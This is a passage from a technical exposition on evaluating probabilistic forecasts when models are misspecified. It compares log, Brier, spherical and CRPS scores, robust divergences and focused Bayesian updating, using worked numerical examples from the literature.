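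If all ten observed days were rainy, adding a rainy day gives rain a probability of 1, and adding a dry day gives dry weather a probability of 1/11. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 11/12 and 1/12. No outcome gets a probability of zero, so the infinite risk of the plug-in forecast disappears.

In the running example, adding y to the sample moves the mean towards y and multiplies the distance between them by n/(n + 1). The resulting forecast is normal, centred on ȳ, with variance (1 + 1/n)², or 1.21 after ten observations. For d unknown means, the forecast's expected KL divergence exceeds that of the best member by at most d ln(1 + 1/n), which is less than d/n, for any g with a finite mean.

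Forecasts confined to the family have no such limit, because their variance is fixed at 1 and they can't allow for an estimate that is noisier than the model implies. If the true variance is s, no rule for choosing a member can guarantee an excess loss below s/n for every true mean. The table gives the excess over the best member on the scale of twice the KL divergence, for one new outcome after ten observations.

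| True variance | Plug-in | Posterior predictive | Sample minmax predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 5.000 | 0.095 | −4.355 |

The excess of the flat-prior posterior predictive again doesn't depend on the true variance. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that no other forecast has a smaller worst-case excess for this model, even when the true distribution is outside the model.

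Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, shows a larger difference. Consider a case with 5 coefficients, 10,000 observations and comparison models whose log odds can be as large as 10. Leaving constants aside, an earlier lower bound cited by Mourtada and Gaïffas implies that no rule confined to the family can guarantee an excess divergence much below 0.1. A penalised version of their predictor guarantees about 0.01. Each forecast requires two extra fits, one with the new case labelled yes and one with it labelled no, but no sampling from a posterior.

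The guarantee is only relative to the best member. At a true variance of 50, the best member has a loss of 45, so a predictor that beats it by 4.355 still forecasts terribly. In the running example, the predictor's variance approaches 1 as n grows and its loss approaches 0.307. The predictor limits the loss from estimation error, whereas stacking and the predictively oriented posterior aim to reduce the loss that remains even with the best member.

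### A good log score from poor members

The ordinary Bayesian predictive sometimes beats the best member too, and Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments show the downside. The main experiments replace the polynomials described earlier with up to 50 or 100 separate variables. Only the first four matter, each with a coefficient of 0.1. About half of the observations are again "easy" points, with every variable and the outcome equal to zero, and the rest have noise variance 1/20. The best member has the correct four coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40.

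Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. When the model was correct, the ordinary posterior did very well. With the easy points, it again favoured models that were far too complicated, and its squared error was about three times that of the best member up to about 100 observations. It recovered eventually, but took more observations with 100 candidate variables than with 50. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had severe problems with these data.

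Under the log score, the result was the opposite. In one run, the Bayesian predictive was ahead of the best member by more than 30 nats in total after about 90 observations. If the model and prior were right, the probability of such a large lead over a member drawn from the prior would be below one in ten trillion. At the easy points, the mixture's forecasts had a much smaller variance than the best member's, so they gave the outcome zero a very high density. Elsewhere its forecasts were centred in the wrong place and scored somewhat worse, but the gain at the easy points was larger. Forecasts from a single value of θ, either drawn from the posterior or set to its mean, scored very badly over the same period.

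Because some outcomes are exactly zero, the KL divergence from the truth to any density is infinite, so only differences in log score are meaningful here. Grünwald and van Ommen found the same effects, but smaller, when the easy points had a little noise.

An older result by Andrew Barron limits how much worse the mixture can do than its best member under the log score. Summed over n predictions, the Bayesian predictive's expected log score exceeds the best member's by no more than a term that depends on the prior. In these experiments that term is about 3 ln n nats plus a constant, or about 14 nats plus the constant for 100 predictions. The bound holds even if the model is wrong, but it does not guarantee that any member forecasts well.

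The link between log score and squared error holds for single normal models with a given variance but not for mixtures. So the mixing weights that forecast the next outcome best may be a poor guide to the regression curve, the relevant variables or the value of a coefficient. McLatchie and colleagues are right to treat a mixture's advantage over its members as an opportunity, because they want the density, and Grünwald and van Ommen are right to treat it as a hazard, because they want the regression curve.

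The same choice arises when tuning a method. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy raises the likelihood to a power τ below 1, as in the power posteriors of the previous section. They choose τ by the average log score of individual members drawn from the posterior, so combining poor members into a good mixture doesn't improve the score. In the polynomial version of the experiment, this gave a τ of about 0.4 and a much better curve. Choosing τ by leave-one-out cross-validation worked well with squared error but failed badly with the log score. For someone who needs only the log score, they recommend the ordinary posterior predictive.

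## Would another score rank the same wrong models differently?

Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments gave opposite results under the log score and squared error, but squared error depends only on the centre of a forecast. Strictly proper scores evaluate the whole distribution and all rank a perfect forecast first, but they too can rank wrong forecasts differently.

Suppose the true probability of a flood is 0.1, and one forecaster says 0.01 while another says 0.25. Twice the KL divergence is 0.289 for 0.01 and 0.145 for 0.25, so 0.25 has the better log score. The squared errors are 0.0081 and 0.0225, so 0.01 has the better Brier score. These are already averages under the true probability, so more data won't remove the disagreement. The two scores disagree in this way whenever the second forecast is between 0.19 and about 0.33, and above that range both favor 0.01.

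The same thing can happen in the running example. The model's forecast at θ = 0 has variance 1, which is half the true value, and a rival forecast with mean 0 has variance 4, which is twice the true value. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, studied pairs of this kind under four strictly proper scores. The quadratic score, −2p(y) + ∫p(z)²dz, is a version of the Brier score for densities. The spherical score is −p(y) divided by the square root of ∫p(z)²dz.

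| Divergence from the truth | Variance 1 | Variance 4 | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice KL | 0.307 | 0.193 | Wide |
| Quadratic | 0.021 | 0.015 | Wide |
| Spherical | 0.013 | 0.013 | Tie |
| CRPS | 0.020 | 0.028 | Narrow |

Du warns against concluding that any of these scores favours wide or narrow forecasts in general. The example shows only that someone choosing between the two forecasts could prefer either one, or neither, depending on which of the four reasonable scores they used.

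### When the rankings agree

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that all proper scores rank two forecasters in the same order if both use correct models without estimation error and one knows everything the other knows. The better-informed forecaster then states the true distribution given all the information either of them has, so no proper score can put the other ahead on average.

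*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) simulates three forecasters who state correct distributions based on increasing amounts of information, and two who have the most information but distort their forecasts. The CRPS and the log score both rank the three correct forecasters by how much they know, and put the best-informed one ahead of the two who distort. An improper score instead ranks an overly pessimistic forecaster first.

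If any of the conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score. Patton gives an example with two forecasters who both make the best use of what they know. One can see a regular shock that moves the outcome up or down by 1. The other can see a rare crisis that happens 5 per cent of the time and lowers the outcome by 5. Squared error belongs to a large family of loss functions for which the mean is the best forecast. Some members of this family rank the crisis forecaster first and others the regular-shock forecaster, depending on whether they weigh errors more heavily at low or at high values.

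Another of Patton's simulations imitates daily stock returns, which have a long left tail. It compares two forecasts. One is a normal distribution with an estimated variance, and the other is the empirical distribution of the last 100 returns, which has the right shape on average but is noisy. Patton scored both with a weighted CRPS, which counts errors more in some parts of the scale than in others. The normal forecast's average loss minus that of the empirical distribution was 0.51 with the weight on the left tail, −0.53 with equal weight on both tails and −1.62 with the weight on the right tail. The normal forecast, which has the wrong shape but is more stable, therefore did better except when the weight was on the left tail, where its shape is most wrong.

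Patton also examined one-year forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff did better than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which did better than the households in the Michigan survey. Other loss functions from the same family reversed these rankings. The evidence is thin, because the samples covered at most 136 quarters and none of the differences was statistically significant. Not every ranking depended on the loss function, since one professional forecaster did better than another under every one that Patton tried.

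Patton concludes that anyone who asks for forecasts should announce the exact loss function in advance. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) adds that the choice has to come before anyone looks at the data, since an evaluator could otherwise pick the score that gives the ranking they want.

### Which errors cost more

Earlier, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 for a true probability of 0.7 had the same Brier divergence, but 0.6 had the lower KL divergence. The spherical score reverses the log score's order, with a divergence of 0.0127 for 0.6 and 0.0097 for 0.8. Machete (2012) proves in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that this pattern is general for yes-or-no events. When two forecasts miss by the same amount in opposite directions, the log score ranks the more uncertain forecast higher, and the spherical score ranks the more confident one higher.

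The log score's penalty for overconfidence can outweigh a small advantage in accuracy. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.79 is closer to it than a forecast of 0.6, but has a KL divergence of 0.0223, compared with 0.0216 for 0.6. Machete notes that the log score doesn't always reward vagueness, because when both forecasts are too uncertain, it tends to be better for the sharper one.

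Machete extends the result to densities under stronger conditions. The error must add on one side of zero what it removes at the mirror-image point on the other, and the true density must lean to one side. The quadratic score and the CRPS rank an error and its mirror image equally.

### Zeros and outliers

A forecast that gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite log score, the harshest penalty for overconfidence. Machete replies that nobody should give zero probability to a possible event. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, avoids zero by giving dry weather a probability of 1/12 after ten rainy days, as the sample minmax predictor did.

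That reply works for a forecaster who can change the number, but some forecasts come as a list of simulated or past values. Patton's empirical distribution puts all its probability on 100 past returns, so its log score would be infinite for any new value. A forecaster has to smooth such a list into a density first, and the score depends partly on the smoothing. Krüger and colleagues found that a sample can replace a distribution under very mild conditions with the CRPS, but only under fairly strict ones with the log score.

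Outliers cause a related problem when fitting a model by the log score. Jewson and colleagues drew 1,000 observations from a distribution that is standard normal 99 per cent of the time and normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 the rest of the time. They fitted a normal model with unknown mean and variance. The KL-closest normal has the mixture's mean and variance, 0.05 and 1.49, so 1 per cent of the outcomes raise the variance by about half.

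A standard normal describes the other 99 per cent exactly, but on the scale of twice the KL divergence it is worse than this fit by 0.093 per observation. The ranking reverses under the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The standard normal's distance from the truth is 0.008, compared with about 0.095 for the KL-closest normal.

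Jewson and colleagues argue that total variation matters more for decisions. If a forecast is within ε of the truth in total variation and the decision maker's utility always lies between 0 and 1, acting on the forecast loses at most 2ε in expected utility. This is because the expected utility computed from the forecast is off by at most ε for any action, so it can be ε too high for the chosen action and ε too low for the best one. Here such a decision maker could lose at most 0.015 with the standard normal and 0.19 with the KL fit.

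The limit on utility is essential. An outcome above 5 has a true probability of about 1 in 200, but the standard normal gives it about 1 in 3.5 million and the KL-closest normal about 1 in 40,000. An insurer who has to pay for such outcomes would do badly with the standard normal and only somewhat better with the KL fit. The log score is sensitive to the tails, but a model of the wrong shape can still get them very wrong, even after the fit has given up accuracy in the centre.

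### Robust divergences

Jewson and colleagues keep the model and change the divergence that the fit minimises. Their method uses general Bayesian updating, which Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed in 2016. It replaces the likelihood with an exponentiated loss:

$$\pi(\theta\mid y)\propto\pi(\theta)\exp\left\{-\sum_{i=1}^{n}S\left[p(\cdot\mid\theta),y_i\right]\right\}.$$

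With the log score as S, this is the ordinary posterior. The most practical alternative is the score for the density power divergence:

$$S(p,y)=-\frac1\beta\,p(y)^{\beta}+\frac{1}{1+\beta}\int p(z)^{1+\beta}\,dz.$$

As β approaches 0, fitting by this score becomes fitting by the log score, and β = 1 gives half the quadratic score. For β between 0 and 1, the fit weights each observation by p(y)^β. With β = 0.5 and a standard normal, an outcome at 5 gets about 0.002 times the weight of an outcome at 0, whereas the log score weights them equally.

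In the experiment, Jewson and colleagues found that this method with β = 0.5 described the main 99 per cent of the data well. Fits based on total variation and on the alpha-divergence, which lies between KL and Hellinger, also described it well. The Hellinger fit had too small a variance, which they attributed to its inefficiency in small samples. On 1,059 measurements from music recordings, a robustly fitted normal distribution matched the bulk of the data much better than the ordinary fit did.

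Robustness has drawbacks. If the model is right, the robust posteriors are wider than the ordinary one for the same data. Total variation and the alpha-divergence, like Hellinger, require an estimate of g, which is hard to get when each observation has many components. The density power divergence doesn't need one, but with many components every density is tiny, and if β is badly chosen, most of the data can have almost no effect on the update. Jewson and colleagues still recommend KL when the tails matter a great deal, when the modeller trusts the model's tails, or when the sample is very small.

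### Near misses

The log score does not account for how close a forecast came to the outcome. Suppose a reservoir's level rises to 5 metres. One forecast gave a probability of 0.1 to 5 metres and 0.9 to 6 metres, and another gave 0.1 to 5 metres and 0.9 to 10 metres. Both have a log score of 2.303.

The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probability and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The gap here is 0.9 between 5 metres and the forecast's other level, so the scores are 0.81 and 4.05. An equivalent formula is

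$$\mathrm{CRPS}(p,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the forecast's average distance from the outcome, and the second is a credit for spread, which stops the score from simply rewarding a single confident guess. A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

Du argues that this sensitivity to distance can go badly wrong. For a given forecast, the outcome with the best CRPS is the forecast's median, even if the forecast gives almost no probability to values near it. Du illustrates this with two-humped forecasts, and we can construct a numerical example. Suppose one forecast has two equal normal humps at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.2, and another has the same humps at 0 and 2. If the outcome is 0, the first forecast gave it a density of about 0.000007 and the second about 1.0. Yet the first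 forecast gets the better CRPS, 0.444 compared with 0.523.

The problem also affects fitting. If the outcomes all fall very near 0, choosing the centre of the two humps by CRPS puts it at 0, so both humps miss the data, whereas the log score puts one hump on the data. Fitting by a proper score would not cause this miss if the model could match the true distribution, so the miss comes from combining a wrong model with a score that rewards putting probability near the outcome.

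Whether this is a fault depends on how the forecast is used. Someone whose loss is proportional to the distance between the outcome and what they prepared for has reason to prefer the forecast centred on 0, whose mass lies 1 unit away on average, compared with 1.08 for the other. But that forecast would badly mislead someone who wants to know which outcomes are possible.

Du also shows that a change of scale can reverse a CRPS ranking. In one example, the ranking of two wind-speed forecasts flips at an observed speed of 11.5. When the same forecasts are scored as wind power, which grows with the cube of speed, the ranking flips at about 11.9 instead. Between those speeds, the better forecast depends on the scale. A wind-farm operator who sells power can score power, but a weather service with many kinds of users has no single scale that suits them all.

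Du reasonably recommends always including the log score in an evaluation, but someone who reports several scores still has to decide what to do when they rank the models differently. Patton warns that averaging across measures could hide a model's real advantage on the measure that matters.

### Fitting by the score that matters

The best parameter value changes with the score when the model is wrong. Patton gives an example in which y is x² plus noise, x is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and the forecaster fits a straight line. Squared error gives the line 2x. A loss function that puts more weight on errors at low forecasts gives x + 0.75, and one that puts more weight on errors at high forecasts gives 4x − 3. The mean is the best forecast under all three, so they would give the same fit if the model included x².

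A forecaster who cares about one part of the distribution can therefore fit the model to that part. Counting tail outcomes more heavily makes the log score improper, a problem Cees Diks and colleagues avoided in 2011 with the censored likelihood score. If the outcome falls in the region of interest, the score is −ln p(y). Otherwise, it is minus the log of the total probability the forecast gave to outcomes outside the region. This is the same as the log score when exact values are observed only inside the region.

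In the running example, the top tenth of outcomes fall above 1.81. If that is the region, the model at θ = 0 gives it a probability of only 3.5 per cent. The censored score is best on average at θ = 0.58, where the model gives the region 11 per cent and the score's divergence falls from 0.065 to 0.010. The forecast's width is fixed, so raising this probability means moving the whole forecast to the right. That lowers the probability of the bottom tenth of outcomes to 0.8 per cent and raises twice the KL divergence from 0.307 to 0.648.

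Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2019), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, apply the general Bayesian update with such scores. They simulated 2,500 returns with changing volatility and a long left tail, then made 2,000 one-step forecasts, starting with the first 500 returns and updating as more arrived. The simplest model was a normal ARCH model, whose variance depends on the size of the last surprise. In a GARCH model, the variance also depends on its previous value. The most flexible model was a mixture of a GARCH model and a skewed ARCH model. The table compares the ordinary posterior with one that focuses on the top tenth of returns, with signs changed so that lower is better.

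| Model | Upper-tail score, ordinary | Upper-tail score, focused | Log score, ordinary | Log score, focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH | 0.275 | 0.240 | 1.361 | 3.007 |
| GARCH | 0.275 | 0.235 | 1.336 | 3.121 |
| Mixture | 0.245 | 0.241 | 1.290 | 1.290 |

With the ARCH model, the focused forecast gained 0.035 nats per forecast in the upper tail but lost 1.65 nats in overall log score, which means it gave the actual returns about a fifth of the density that the ordinary forecast did, as a geometric average. Focusing on the lower tail helped less (0.409 to 0.394) because the ordinary ARCH forecast was already close to the truth there. Fitting by the CRPS hardly changed the CRPS (0.530 to 0.529).

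In the mixture row, replacing the ARCH model with the mixture and keeping the ordinary posterior gives most of the tail improvement and also improves the overall log score. This suggests that changing the model is a better way to improve the tail forecast than focusing, which is worthwhile mainly for someone who can't find a better model and needs only the tail.

Loaiza-Maya and colleagues also report that, for returns on the S&P 500 and a US dollar index, the focused update improved the chosen score in almost all cases, and focusing on the tails gave more accurate estimates of extreme losses. They then fitted a standard smoothing model to 23,000 annual series from the M4 forecasting competition, using one of the competition's own scores, which rewards narrow intervals that contain the outcome. This almost always beat fitting the same model by maximum likelihood, and in many cases it also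 beat the competition's four top-ranked methods.

Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, found that the method helps only if the model is compatible enough with the truth to respond to the score. In the running example, for instance, the quadratic score, the spherical score and the CRPS all lead to θ = 0, as the log score does, because the mean is the only parameter and the truth is symmetric. Focusing also gains nothing in large samples if the model is right. In small samples, Patton notes, estimating with a score that uses the data inefficiently can give worse forecasts even by that same score.

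### From the decision to the score

A forecaster who knows how people will use the forecast can derive the score from the decision, as in the umbrella example. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) gives a general rule for turning a point-forecast loss function into a proper score, which is to evaluate it at the forecast's best point forecast for that loss. This is the forecast's mean for squared error and its median for absolute error.

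Suppose that people using the flood forecasts of 0.01 and 0.25 can pay c to prevent a loss of 1. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of a flood is above c, and the true probability is 0.1. Someone with c = 0.05 who trusts the forecast of 0.01 doesn't pay, and loses 0.1 on average instead of 0.05. Someone with c = 0.2 who trusts the forecast of 0.25 pays 0.2 to avoid an average loss of 0.1. The better forecast therefore depends on the user's costs.

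The Brier and log scores are averages over users with different costs. If c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average avoidable loss is half the squared error, and 0.01 is the better forecast. If users with cost c count in proportion to 1/[c(1 − c)], the total is the KL divergence. For a true probability π and a forecast q,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_q^{\pi}\frac{\pi-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc.$$

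This weighting counts someone with c = 0.01 about 25 times as much as someone with c = 0.5. The log score therefore suits forecasts for people who can protect themselves cheaply against large losses. Patton cites 2016 work by Werner Ehm and colleagues that uses decompositions of this kind to check whether one forecast scores better than another under every suitable score.

Machete's recommendations partly fit this pattern. For UK droughts, Machete recommends the log score, because water companies that underestimate the risk may not restrict use in time. Restrictions do much less harm than a shortage, so c is low. For inflation, Machete recommends the spherical score, because overstating the chance of extreme inflation could set off panic buying. That argument is weaker, since the harm comes from publishing the forecast, and a score that only compares forecasts with outcomes doesn't measure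 that harm.

A water company that knows its own costs doesn't need either score. If restrictions cost 2 per cent of what a shortage would, and the true risk is 0.1, a forecast of 0.01 has an avoidable loss of 0.08. Forecasts of 0.25 and 0.9 both have none, because both lead the company to impose restrictions. If restrictions later came to cost 20 per cent of a shortage, the forecast of 0.9 would lead the company to impose them needlessly, and its earlier avoidable loss of zero would have given no sign of this.
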